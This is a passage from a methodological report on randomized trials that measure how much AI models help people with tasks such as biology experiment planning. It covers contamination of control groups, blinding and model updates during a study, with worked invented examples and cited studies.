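| Random assignment | Chance alone decides who gets the study model | Staff let a keen recruit switch arms |
| No interference | One person's assignment doesn't affect another's result | A labmate in the AI arm passes on tips |
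| Exclusion restriction | Assignment affects results only by changing whether people use AI | "Using AI" means a different tool in each arm |
| Relevance | Assignment changes how many people use AI | Nearly all controls use AI anyway |
| Monotonicity | There are no defiers | A scientist who would have ignored the study model picks up her phone because she resents the ban |

In the running example, everyone in the AI arm uses AI and so do 30% of the controls. The Wald estimate is 20.6 / 0.7, or 29.4 points, which is 3.4 too many. The exclusion restriction has failed. The cheaters are always-takers, so the method assumes that assignment made no difference to them. But in the AI arm they would have had the study model and passed 60% of the time, while in the control arm they had their own weaker tools and passed 52% of the time. Assignment was worth 8 points to them:

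20.6 = 0.7 × 26 + 0.3 × 8

Dividing by 0.7 attributes those extra 2.4 points to the compliers. This problem wouldn't arise in a drug trial where controls obtained the same pill elsewhere, but scientists with private subscriptions will usually use a different model from the one in the trial. The Wald estimate will therefore tend to overcorrect when the study model is better than theirs.

Defiers are probably rare, but they can distort the estimate more. De Chaisemartin (2014) notes that when they exist, the method estimates a weighted difference between the effects on compliers and on defiers, which can be negative even if AI helps both. Suppose 60% of people are compliers who gain 10 points from AI, 20% are defiers who gain 40, and the rest make the same choice about using AI in either arm. The gap between the arms is 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = −2 points and the difference in AI use is 0.6 − 0.2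 = 0.4, so the Wald estimate is −2 / 0.4 = −5 points.

### A formula for contamination

The correction can allow for a secret tool that is weaker than the study model. Let T be the true gap between the study model and withdrawal, G the gap the trial observes, c the share of controls who used AI, and k the average number of points those controls gained by using it. The cheating raises the control arm's pass rate by c × k, so

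G = T − c × k

In the example, c is 0.3 and k is 52 − 34 = 18 points, so the estimate is 26 − (0.3 × 18) = 20.6 points. Researchers correct it by adding c × k back.

Researchers can estimate c, the share of controls who secretly used AI, from surveys, logs and detection software. It is harder to estimate k, the average number of points those controls gained from AI, because nobody knows how they would have done without it. A range for k is often easier to defend than a single value. If the secret tools did no harm, k is at least zero, so the true gap T is at least as large as the measured gap G, which is 20.6 points. If these controls gained no more from their own tools than people gain on average from the study model, k is at most T. Setting k equal to T gives T = G / (1 − c), or 29.4 points. Under both assumptions, the true gap is between 20.6 and 29.4 points. The upper end is the Wald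 estimate, because that method treats the secret tools as if they were as good as the study model.

A trial that also has a usual-tools arm can go further than a range. If U is that arm's pass rate and C is the contaminated control arm's, the pass rate without AI is

W = (C − c × U) / (1 − c)

With the example's figures, this gives (39.4 − 0.3 × 52) / 0.7 = 34%, which recovers the true gap exactly. The correction assumes that the cheaters resemble the other scientists and that people use AI as well in secret as in the open. A control who checks one step on her phone in the corridor probably gains less than a colleague with the same chatbot open all day.

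The range also assumes that the cheaters resemble everyone else. G = T − c × k holds for any kind of cheater if k is the cheaters' own gain, but the upper limit is valid only if k is no larger than T, the average gain over all participants. In the first row of the earlier table, the weaker scientists cheat and go from 20% to 52%. They gain 32 points from a mediocre tool, while the average scientist gains 26 from a better one. The trial observes 16.4 points, which gives a range of 16.4 to 23.4 and excludes the true value of 26. This could happen in a real trial, because the people who cheat may well be those who need AI most.

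The upper limit also fails if the scientists' own tools beat the study model, as could happen when a developer tests a small model, or one that refuses many requests, against controls who subscribe to the best product on the market. Suppose the cheaters' own tools gave them a pass rate of 70%. The control arm would pass 44.8% of the time, and the observed gap would be 15.2 points. Dividing that gap by 0.7 gives an upper limit of 21.7 points, which is below the true effect of 26. The lower limit can also fail if a chatbot misleads the people who consult it. Before using the range, researchers should ask cheaters which tools they used and, if possible, test those tools on the task.

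### When the AI arm ignores the study model

Some people in the AI arm will try the study model, dislike it and go back to the chatbot they know. If 10% of the arm does this, its pass rate falls to 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 52 = 59.2%, and with the same cheating among controls the observed gap is 19.8 points. Each of these people loses the T − k points by which the study model beats the usual tools. If s is their share of the AI arm,

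G = T − c × k − s × (T − k)

and solving for the true gap gives

T = (G + (c − s) × k) / (1 − s)

which is (19.8 + 0.2 × 18) / 0.9, or 26 points.

The Wald estimate now also depends on what counts as using AI, and it is wrong under both of the following definitions. If any AI counts, all of the AI arm and 30% of the controls used it, so the estimate is 19.8 / 0.7 = 28.3 points. If only the study model counts, 90% of the AI arm and none of the controls used it, so the estimate is 19.8 / 0.9 = 22 points.

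Whether to correct for people who ignored the model depends on what the team wants to measure. If scientists outside the trial would ignore the model too, then not using it is part of the effect of having access. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, a study of software developers at three companies, similarly note that a manager who plans to offer a tool without requiring anyone to use it may care most about the intention-to-treat effect, which includes the people who never open it. Cheating by controls should be corrected for even then, because the comparison was supposed to be with no AI. A team interested in access would therefore correct only for the cheating and report 19.8 + 5.4 = 25.2 points. For a worst-case estimate of misuse, both corrections make sense, because a determined attacker would presumably choose the best tool available.

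### Copilot in 66 companies

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the definition of use can matter. The paper analyses data on 7,137 office workers in an experiment at 66 large firms. About half the workers, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into email, documents and video meetings, for six months. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Firms didn't require anyone to use it. About 10% of those who received Copilot never opened it, and the median worker used it in 39% of weeks. Average use varied between firms from 6.3% to 75% of weeks, and some controls also obtained licences.

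Before the experiment, workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Assignment to Copilot reduced this by an estimated 1.29 hours (intention-to-treat, standard error 0.19). The instrumental-variable estimate, for regular use of Copilot, is a reduction of 3.56 hours (standard error 0.44), or 31%. Dillon and colleagues counted people as regular users only if they used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The ratio of the two estimates implies that assignment raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points. If a single use in six months had been enough to count, the increase would have been close to 90 percentage points and the instrumental-variable estimate about 1.4 hours.

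The estimate of 3.56 hours relies on a strong exclusion restriction, which is that Copilot saved no time for people who used it in fewer than half of the weeks. Roughly half of the workers with Copilot were occasional users like this. If each of them saved, hypothetically, half an hour a week, they would account for about a quarter of an hour of the average saving, and the estimate for regular users would fall to about 2.9 hours. The 3.56 hours may therefore overstate the effect of regular use, but the 1.29 hours are still a sound estimate of the effect of handing out licences.

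Neither figure compares AI with no AI. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the same experiment, notes that most workers could also use tools such as ChatGPT, so the control group was in effect a usual-tools control. Microsoft's software recorded use of Copilot but not of rival products, so c was unknown for AI in general. A trial of scientists that logs only the study model would have the same gap.

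### What contamination costs in participants

Contamination also makes an effect harder to detect. By the earlier rule of thumb, a trial needs about 60 people per arm to detect the full 26-point gap, but about 94, or 1.6 times as many, to detect the 20.6 points that remain after 30% of controls have cheated. With only 60 per arm, the chance of detecting the effect would drop from just over 80% to a little over 60%. If the tools that controls secretly use are as good as the study model, the required sample grows by a factor of roughly 1 / (1 − c)², where c is the share of controls who cheat. That factor is about 2 when 30% cheat and 4 when half do.

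No correction recovers this loss. With 60 people per arm, the 20.6-point estimate has a margin of error of about 17.5 points. Dividing both by 0.7 gives 29.4 points with a margin of about 25, so the corrected interval excludes zero only if the uncorrected one does. The true margin is even wider because c is also an estimate.

Cui and colleagues had this problem in a trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Microsoft began offering it to a random half of 1,746 developers in September 2022, but only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Reminder emails the following February raised that to 42.5%. By then, developers in the control group had heard about such tools and were asking for access, so the company ended the trial early, in April 2023. By January 2024, 75.6% of the original AI arm and 64.0% of the controls had adopted Copilot. A Wald estimate based on that gap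 alone would divide the difference in outcomes between the arms by 0.116, which multiplies both the difference and its margin of error by almost nine.

The researchers kept the later data but gave more weight to the periods when adoption differed most between the arms. Their estimate for one measure of code quality, the share of reviewers who approved a developer's proposed changes, varies with the method. The intention-to-treat estimate is an increase of 3.8%, the ordinary instrumental-variable estimate is 24.0% (standard error 11.5), and the weighted version is 9.9% (standard error 3.3). Their main result, which combines experiments at all three companies, is that developers who used Copilot completed 26% more tasks. Even with 4,867 developers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

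That 26% applies to developers who adopted Copilot because of the offer. Cui and colleagues say it could be higher than the average effect for all developers if those with the most to gain responded to the emails, or lower if the emails mainly reached people who wrote little code. Their limited evidence suggests that whether it is higher or lower may differ between companies.

### Varying the assumptions

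Since c and k are both uncertain, a single corrected figure suggests more precision than the data allow. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists contamination of control groups among the threats to a trial and calls for sensitivity analyses, which recalculate a result under different assumptions. For an observed gap of 20.6 points, the corrected uplift would be:

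| Share of controls who used AI (c) | They gained 9 points (k = 9) | They gained 18 points (k = 18) | They gained as much as the study model gives (k = T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.5 | 22.4 | 22.9 |
| 20% | 22.4 | 24.2 | 25.8 |
| 30% | 23.3 | 26.0 | 29.4 |
| 40% | 24.2 | 27.8 | 34.3 |

The values of c in such a table should go well above the share of controls who admit using AI. If 30% used AI but only half of them say so, the researchers would set c at 15%. With k at 18 points, they would report an uplift of 23.3 points, and their upper limit would be 20.6 / 0.85, or 24.2, still below the true 26. They should also choose the ranges before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick the row that gives the uplift they want.

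Researchers can also work backwards from the decision. If a company's cut-off is 15 points, the observed 20.6 exceeds it, and correcting for contamination could only raise the estimate. If the cut-off is 25 points, contamination must have lowered the estimate by at least 4.4 points for the true effect to reach it. If 30% of controls cheated, they would need to have gained about 15 points each, which is plausible in this example. If 10% cheated, they would need to have gained 44 points each, far more than the study model provides. The decision then depends on whether the share of cheaters was nearer 10% or 30%, which better monitoring or a more careful survey could help settle.

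Correcting for contamination may not matter much in a small trial. With 60 people per arm, the margin of error is 17.5 points either way, much larger than the 8.8 points between the lower and upper limits for contamination. With 620 per arm, the margin shrinks to about 5 points, which is comparable to the uncertainty about contamination.

A correction also barely changes a result near zero. In the Active Site trial, 14% of the controls used AI if we count everyone who skipped the survey question as a user. If their AI was as good as the AI arm's, dividing by the remaining 86% changes the estimate from −1.4 to −1.6 points and raises the upper end of the confidence interval from 6.9 to about 8.

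## What can be blinded when participants cannot

Even if nobody in the control group uses AI, participants in an uplift trial know whether they have it, and that knowledge can change how they work. Drug trials deal with this problem by blinding, which means hiding the assignment from patients and usually also from doctors and the people who judge the results. An uplift trial can hide the assignment from almost everyone except the person doing the task.

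### Why a chatbot has no placebo

A placebo for a chatbot is hard to make, because a placebo has to pass for the treatment while doing nothing. A sugar pill can do both because patients can't see what a pill does inside them, but scientists judge a chatbot by its answers. A trained biologist would soon notice if a sham chatbot gave vague or false answers, and they might mislead her until she did. Answers good enough to convince her would also help her. Paskov and colleagues add that people use these systems openly, in conversation, and for the central part of the task, so little about the treatment can be hidden.

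Researchers have faked AI that supposedly works in the background. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants, in which people solved word puzzles either with no support or with an interface they believed an AI was adapting to them. Nobody had AI, but those who thought they did expected to do better, and afterwards believed they had. People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but this is weak evidence that belief improved scores, since people who are good at puzzles have reason to expect a high score.

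*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023) found that people performed better and responded faster with a fake AI system, even when the researchers had told them to expect a poor one. But *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), which tested computer mice, found that a supposed AI feature raised expectations without improving measured performance. That paper describes earlier findings on objective performance as inconsistent. Word puzzles and mouse movements are very different from planning an experiment, so these studies show that belief in AI can matter, but not how much it would matter to a biologist.

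### Which way each bias pushes

| Bias | What happens | Effect on measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Raised confidence with AI | People persist for longer, or trust answers they should have checked | Up if they persist, down if they trust bad answers |
| Reduced effort among controls | People who feel they got the worse deal give up early | Up |
| Rivalry among controls | People try to prove they can manage without AI | Down |
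| Different drop-out | More people leave one arm than the other | Depends on who leaves and how researchers count them |
| Graders who favour one arm | Graders recognise AI-assisted work and reward or punish it | Up if they like it, down if they don't |

Evaluators sometimes call rivalry the John Henry effect, after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. Both rivalry and discouragement are plausible among scientists. A senior virologist may take a ban on AI as a challenge, while a postdoc who uses it every day may see the session as a waste of time. If a trial contains both kinds of people, the two biases partly cancel, and evaluators cannot detect either from the control arm's average.

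Drop-out can bias the estimated uplift up or down, depending on how the researchers count the people who leave. In the running invented example, 60% of biologists pass the planning task with the study model and 34% pass with AI withdrawn, so the true uplift is 26 points. If 20 of 100 controls drop out, only 2 of whom would have passed, 32 of the remaining 80 pass. Leaving out the 20 gives a control pass rate of 40% and an apparent uplift of 20 points. Counting them all as fails gives a control pass rate of 32% and an apparent uplift of 28 points. The second figure is closer here because most of the people who left would have failed.

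### How large the bias is in medicine

Some medical trials have randomly assigned patients to either a blinded or an unblinded comparison, which directly tests the effect of blinding. Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues (2014) reviewed 12 such trials in *Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials*. When patients rated their own symptoms, the unblinded comparisons exaggerated the benefit by an average of 0.56 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect of many useful treatments. But ten of the trials tested acupuncture. In the other two, the average exaggeration was 0.17 standard deviations, which chance could explain. Control patients who knew they were getting no treatment were also about 1.8 times as likely to drop out as those who received a placebo.

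A larger study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), compared the results of blinded and unblinded trials in 142 meta-analyses, each of which pools several trials of one treatment. It found no average difference, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a bias large enough to matter. Trials that blind patients may also differ in other ways from those that don't. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding as a safeguard.

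The medical evidence probably transfers best to trials that ask scientists to rate their own productivity, because such ratings resemble patients' reports of their symptoms. Optimism is less able to bias the results when a trial counts living cells or has blinded graders mark a plan. But an objective outcome protects an uplift trial less well than a drug trial, because a scientist can improve a plan by trying harder, whereas a patient usually can't shrink a tumour that way.

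### METR's early-2025 trial

People's beliefs about how much AI helps them can also be badly wrong. The best-known example comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which reports the trial METR ran before the one in which developers held tasks back. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a random draw decided whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

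| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| The developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured in the trial | +19% |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed afterwards that they had needed about 80 minutes with it, but the trial's estimate was 119. The size of the slowdown is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 40%), but even the lower end is far from a 20% saving. The developers were wrong about whether AI made tasks longer or shorter, but they could tell a long task from a short one, since their forecasts correlated reasonably well with the times they actually took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

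Developers reported their own working times, which makes the result more convincing, although self-reporting is normally a weakness in an unblinded trial. If their belief in AI had biased the reports, the reported times for AI tasks should have been shorter than the actual times.

The trial can't show how much the developers' optimism changed their performance, because it had no group with lower expectations. Becker and colleagues think optimism may have slowed developers down by leading them to use AI when they would have been quicker without it. Several developers said being in the experiment sometimes made them overuse it. But the researchers found no clear difference between developers who said they had used AI as normal and those who said they had experimented or used it as much as possible. Developers also chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. If they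 saved the AI-free tasks for when they felt fresh, that would have exaggerated the slowdown. None reported doing so, but the researchers couldn't rule it out.

The early 2025 result doesn't show whether today's models slow work, or by how much. The gap between participants' beliefs about AI's effect on their speed and the measured effect is more likely to recur, since it persisted after many hours of use. A team that asks habitual users how much faster AI makes them, instead of using a control group, could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong, as it would have in this trial.

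### Beliefs in the Active Site trial

In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues surveyed participants in weeks 2 and 8 about their chances of success, their speed and the number of attempts they needed. Between the two surveys, the controls became more confident in AI, while participants in the AI arm became less convinced that it was helping.

Participants in the AI arm could judge the models from direct experience. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the tasks, and both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Controls could only imagine what AI would have done for them, and may have blamed its absence for problems the AI arm also had.

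If controls had become discouraged as a result, their effort should have dropped more than the AI arm's. Participants rated their workload throughout, and the ratings don't show a larger drop among controls.

| Average rating | Controls, week 1 | Controls, week 8 | AI arm, week 1 | AI arm, week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Frustration | 5.1 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.1 |

Individual ratings typically varied by about two points, so the differences between the arms are small. Similar numbers stopped early or missed too many sessions, with 12 of the 76 controls and 13 of the 77 people in the AI arm doing so. This is reassuring about discouragement, although the ratings only cover people who were still working on a task. It also may not apply to experts, because these participants were novices learning something new, and a scientist who has to give up a tool she relies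 on every day could react more strongly.

The trial collected its baseline surveys in the fifth session, several days after everyone had learned their arm. A survey before randomization would have shown what people expected of AI before they knew whether they would have access to it. The researchers could then have checked whether uplift was largest among the people who expected the most from AI.

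### Hiding the arm from staff and analysts

The same trial is a good model for blinding everyone except the participants. An independent statistician made the random draw and uploaded the result to a database that concealed it from the staff. Participants had a secret code for submitting samples and a pseudonym, such as "Wise Wolf", for everyday use. Two coordinators who knew the assignments carried the samples, but had no part in designing the study, assessing the outcomes or analysing the data. The team mixed samples from both arms and assessed them in batches, because staff might otherwise have guessed that the earliest samples came from people with AI.

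Instruments took most of the measurements, so few depended on a grader's judgment. The analysts wrote their plan and code before they learned who was in which arm, and a blinded committee of three decided which participants had attended enough to be included in the per-protocol analysis.

This mattered because the team changed some of its rules. After the study ended, it cut the pass mark for one task to a fifth of the original value because participants had received too little material to reach the old one. It also replaced the planned statistical test, which was unsuitable for so few successes. Both changes had good reasons, but a team that knew the assignments could have picked the pass mark that gave the result it wanted. Hong and colleagues made both decisions before unblinding, so readers don't have to trust that they chose fairly.

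The arms worked in separate rooms, so any staff member who saw a participant at work could have learned which arm she was in. The paper reports no test of whether staff could guess participants' arms.

A trial in which experts write plans can use the same approach at lower cost. An administrator gives each plan a random ID and removes names, timestamps and file properties. Analysts receive a dataset that labels the arms A and B and omits anything that would identify the arms, such as logs of chatbot use. If arm A does much better, the analysts will probably guess that it had the AI. It is safer for them to write and test the analysis code on data with randomly shuffled arm labels, and to swap in the real labels only when the code is final.

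### Graders who recognise AI writing

Graders need blinding most when the outcome depends on judgement. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) compares blinded and unblinded assessments of the same outcome in 21 medical trials. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's odds ratio by 36% on average, although the results varied widely and some trials showed the opposite bias. A bias of this size would make the invented biologists' true uplift of 26 points look like about 36 points.

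Removing names from answers may not blind the graders, because the writing style can reveal which arm a participant was in. In the study by Scale AI and SecureBio, access to AI made answers longer and more likely to contain step-by-step lists. Even without realizing it, a grader may mistake that style for thoroughness and pass a plan with a hidden flaw, which raises the measured uplift, or may mark the answer down because they are tired of AI prose, which lowers it.

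One remedy is to have an editor rewrite every plan in a standard format before grading. This has several costs:

- At two hours per plan, 120 plans would take six working weeks, and the editor has to know enough biology to keep the meaning intact.
- An editor may fill a gap or fix an ambiguity without noticing. If the controls' plans are messier, they gain more from this, and the measured uplift shrinks.
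- Clear writing may be part of what AI contributes. If a colleague would have to follow the plan at the bench, a grader who never sees the original can't judge whether it is easy to follow.

Having a chatbot do the editing would save most of the time it takes, but the chatbot could also correct scientific mistakes in the control group's work, which would give that group AI help at the last step.

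To test whether rewriting is necessary, researchers could have one group of graders mark a sample of plans as written and another group mark the rewritten versions. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of the AI arm's plans pass as written and 54% pass after rewriting, while the controls' pass rates are 34% and 33%. The uplift falls from 26 to 21 percentage points. The graders could have been rewarding the style of the AI arm's plans, or the editor could have lost details that only those plans contained. Researchers would have to compare the two versions of each plan to find out which.

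Standardising the format from the start usually takes less work. Everyone can fill in the same form, with a fixed set of questions and a word limit for each. Graders can then mark specific decisions, such as whether the plan includes a suitable control experiment, rather than giving an overall impression. The form's headings give both arms some help by reminding people what a plan should contain. That may reduce the uplift if the model is good at reminding people of steps they forgot.

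### Testing whether blinding worked

To test the blinding, researchers ask people to guess the arm, with "don't know" as a permitted answer. The Bang index, named after the statistician Heejung Bang, summarises the guesses for one arm at a time:

Bang index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers

Suppose graders look at 100 plans from the AI arm. They correctly guess "AI" for 60, wrongly guess "no AI" for 25 and are unsure about 15. The index is (60 − 25) / 100 = 0.35. It would be 1 if every guess were right, 0 if right and wrong guesses were equal in number, and −1 if every guess were wrong. If the 100 answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.52, so the graders did better than chance. With only a few graders, the answers won't be independent and the true interval is wider.

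An index of 0.35 in one arm doesn't by itself mean that graders can tell the arms apart, because that also depends on the result for the controls' plans.

| Guesses about 100 control plans | Index for controls | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 "no AI", 25 "AI", 15 unsure | 0.35 | Graders can often tell which arm a plan came from |
| 25 "no AI", 60 "AI", 15 unsure | −0.35 | Graders suspect AI everywhere and can't tell the arms apart |

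In the second case, the blinding worked even though the graders guessed correctly for most of the AI arm's plans. Researchers should therefore report the index for both arms.

A high index in both arms can also have a harmless cause. If the model helps, the AI arm's plans are better, and a grader who guesses "AI" for every good plan will often be right. Researchers can ask graders for their reasons, to separate guesses based on style ("it has the usual chatbot headings") from guesses based on quality ("it is unusually good"). Asking graders to guess may also prompt them to look for AI in the next plan they mark. To avoid this, a second panel could guess without scoring the plans.

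### Hiding which model a participant has

Researchers can't hide from participants whether they have AI, but they can hide which model it is. In a trial where the control arm uses a reference model, both arms can use the same chat window with the same neutral name, and the researchers can instruct both models not to identify themselves. Everyone knows they might have the new model, so nobody has obviously lost out, and expectations should be about equal in both arms.

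This kind of blinding can fail if the models differ in speed, in how often they refuse requests or in how recent their training data is. A scientist who uses one company's chatbot every day may also recognise its usual style. Researchers can slow the faster model down, but then they are not testing it at its best. To check whether the blinding worked, they can ask participants to guess which model they had and calculate the Bang index for each arm. It is best to ask early, before participants can infer the model from how well the task is going.

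A disguised model also makes it possible to measure the effect of belief separately. Researchers would randomly assign each person both a model and a label, so that some people have the new model but think it is the old one, and others the reverse. With invented pass rates, the result might be:

| | Told it is the new model | Told it is the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new model | 60% | 57% |
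| Has the old model | 53% | 50% |

Here the new model adds 7 points regardless of which model people believe they have, and believing they have the new one adds 3 points whichever model they actually use. The design involves deceiving participants, so an ethics committee would have to approve it and the researchers would have to debrief participants afterwards. By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting the 3-point effect of the label would take about 4,400 people with each label. Researchers could recruit that many people through a website for paid volunteers, but they could not recruit that many trained biologists.

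In a trial with an AI-free arm, the team can still hide the comparison from some participants. An extra group of controls could do the task without AI and without hearing that others have it. They would have less reason to feel rivalry or disappointment, so a difference between their results and those of the ordinary controls would suggest that one of these feelings had affected performance. This design requires an ethics committee's approval and only works if the participants don't talk to each other.

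### Whether expectancy belongs in the estimate

As Paskov and colleagues note, blinding graders and analysts is only a partial remedy, so researchers must still decide whether the effect of expectations counts as part of uplift.

The case for removing the effect of participants' belief in AI is strongest when the result is meant to describe a model. A 3-point gain from that belief would appear with any product that people trusted equally, so it is not evidence that this model needs stronger safeguards than another. Expectations also depend on how the recruiter described the study and what was in the news that month, so two trials of the same model could give different results for reasons unrelated to the model.

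There is a case for counting the confidence people get from knowing they have AI as part of its effect, because nobody outside a trial uses AI without knowing it. If that confidence leads people to attempt work they would otherwise have thought too hard, AI has changed what they do. This could matter a great deal for misuse, where many people may never start because they expect to fail. In the Active Site trial, more people in the AI arm started each of the main tasks. The models may have helped them with the first steps or made the tasks look manageable, and the trial can't separate the two. An assessor who wants to know how many people would attempt a task has reason to count both effects.

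This argument covers only the beliefs of people who have AI. The trial itself creates a control participant's disappointment at losing the random draw and her wish to beat the other arm. Neither would affect a scientist working without AI outside a trial, so researchers should try to keep both out of the estimate even when they want to measure AI's effect in real use.

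## When models change during the study

Researchers can't always stop a model from changing during a trial. A company may release a new version partway through, or adjust the current one without telling anyone. Scientists who do the task after the change receive a different treatment from those who did it before. If controls keep their usual AI tools, those tools can change too.

### Four kinds of change

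| Change | Example | How trial staff find out |
|---|---|---|
| Announced release | A company launches a new flagship model in week six | From the news |
| Silent change to the model or its safety filters | A model with the same name starts refusing requests it used to answer | By testing it, or from participants' complaints |
| Change to the tools around the model | A chatbot gains or loses web search or the ability to run code | From release notes, or when someone misses a feature |
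| Retirement | The company switches off the version the trial was using | From the company's notice |

Paskov and colleagues count the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model), safety filters and plugins as part of the treatment, because changing any of them can affect results even if the model's name stays the same. The interviewee who reported growing refusals had seen this happen. When the team began designing its experiment, public models could run code and install programming tools. The team didn't have the earlier snapshot, so it could only give an impression of how much the model had changed since.

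Paskov and colleagues are more concerned about changes that reach only some participants. If a company updates its model for paying customers first, two scientists in the same arm could use different models on the same day, and the one with the better model might also work in the richer laboratory. Giving everyone in the AI arm the same type of account can reduce this risk. Models are unlikely to change during a one-day task but will probably change several times during a trial that runs for months.

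### How often the leading model changes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of language models' capabilities. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, The Decoder's news report on Epoch AI's analysis, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. At that pace, the leader would change three or four times during a six-month trial.

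This count is only a rough guide to how often a trial's own tools will change. If the AI arm uses one company's model, a rival's release doesn't affect that arm, although some controls who use their usual tools may switch to the rival's model. The count also leaves out unannounced changes and new tools built around existing models.

A team that freezes its study model can expect that model to fall behind newer ones. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 7 points in six months. It describes an 8-point gap as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. We can't convert index points into percentage points of uplift, but a gap of that size is large enough for scientists to notice.

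### New models in the two biology studies

Participants in both biology studies described earlier got new models partway through. In the Active Site trial, the AI arm started on 26 June 2025 with models that included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 series. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August, the 28th of 39 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, the 35th. Hong and colleagues had defined the treatment as access to three companies' families of models, so new releases fitted the definition. They blocked other companies' models to limit variation in treatment strength.

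Everyone in the AI arm got each new model on the same day, and controls had no AI, so the comparison between the arms stayed fair. But the result describes access to whatever those three companies offered that summer, which included GPT-5 for just under a third of the sessions. Comparing the AI arm before and after 7 August wouldn't isolate GPT-5's effect, because by then participants had six weeks' practice and were working on different tasks. Staff released one task only in session 23, and people could start another only after passing an earlier one. The trial used models without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests, so unannounced changes to those filters couldn't affect the results.

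Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection in the Scale AI and SecureBio study. Zhang and colleagues made it available to imitate real-world conditions, and 11% of participants used it. They report that it had no significant impact on the results. If the 11% refers to all 57 participants, that is about six people, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The low usage is more reassuring than the statistical test, because a model that few people used can't have changed the average much.

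The design also offered some protection. The ten people on written tasks alternated between conditions, so both conditions covered roughly the same weeks. They also worked on whichever set of questions had the fewest completed tasks, a rule Zhang and colleagues chose partly so that a change during the study wouldn't fall mainly on one set.

### What a change does to the estimate

Neither study let its controls use AI. When controls use their usual tools, the results in both arms can change over time. The invented biologists pass the planning task 60% of the time with the study model and 52% with their usual tools. Suppose the study model is a frozen snapshot, but the usual tools improve halfway through the trial and raise the controls' pass rate to 58%. Uplift then falls from 8 points to 2. The trial reports the average, 5 points, which doesn't match the uplift in either half and is more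 than twice the uplift at the end.

If the study model also improves, to 68%, uplift is 8 points before the change and 10 after, and the average is 9.

These averages assume that both arms do half their sessions after the change. Suppose instead that 70% of the study arm's sessions come after it, perhaps because scientists heard about the new version and postponed, but only half of the controls' sessions do. The study arm passes 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 68 = 65.6% of the time and the control arm passes 55%. The gap is 10.6 points, larger than the uplift in either period. In general, for this example,

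gap = 8 + 8a − 6b

where a is the share of study-arm sessions that come after the change and b is the share of control sessions that do. The first 8 is the uplift before the change, the second is the study model's improvement, and the 6 is the improvement in the usual tools.

Scheduling the two arms at different times to prevent spillover can make the result depend heavily on which arm goes first. If all the controls work before the change and the whole study arm works after it, a is 1 and b is 0 in the formula, and the gap is 16 points. If the study arm goes first, the gap is 2 points. Separate rooms are a safer way to prevent spillover when tools are improving quickly.

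Controls who work without AI don't benefit from new releases, but contamination distorts the measured uplift more as the tools improve. The frozen model's true uplift over withdrawal is 26 points throughout, but if 30% of withdrawal controls secretly use their usual tools, the measured uplift falls from 20.6 to 18.8 points when those tools improve.

### Freezing, updating or splitting the trial

| Choice | What the result describes | Uplift in the example | Main cost |
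|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the models in both arms | One fixed model against another | 8 points throughout | Both models become dated |
| Freeze only the study model | A fixed model against improving tools | 8, then 2 | The average matches neither period |
| Allow updates in both arms | The products available during the study | 8, then 10 | Nobody can credit the result to one version |
| Report each version separately | Each version's uplift in its own period | 8 and 10 | Each estimate rests on fewer people |

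Freezing the models in both arms requires a reference-model control, because researchers can't freeze the many products that scientists subscribe to on their own. In this case, the reference model happens to perform as well as the usual tools did at the start of the study. Freezing suits a developer deciding whether to release a particular model, since the decision is about that version.

Researchers need the company's help to freeze a commercial model. Paskov and colleagues suggest that providers guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study and provide identifiers for the whole configuration, including the settings around the model. For sensitive models, they suggest access through a secure research environment. An agreement should also cover the model's retirement, because if the guarantee ends before the last session, the trial will still end up with two versions.

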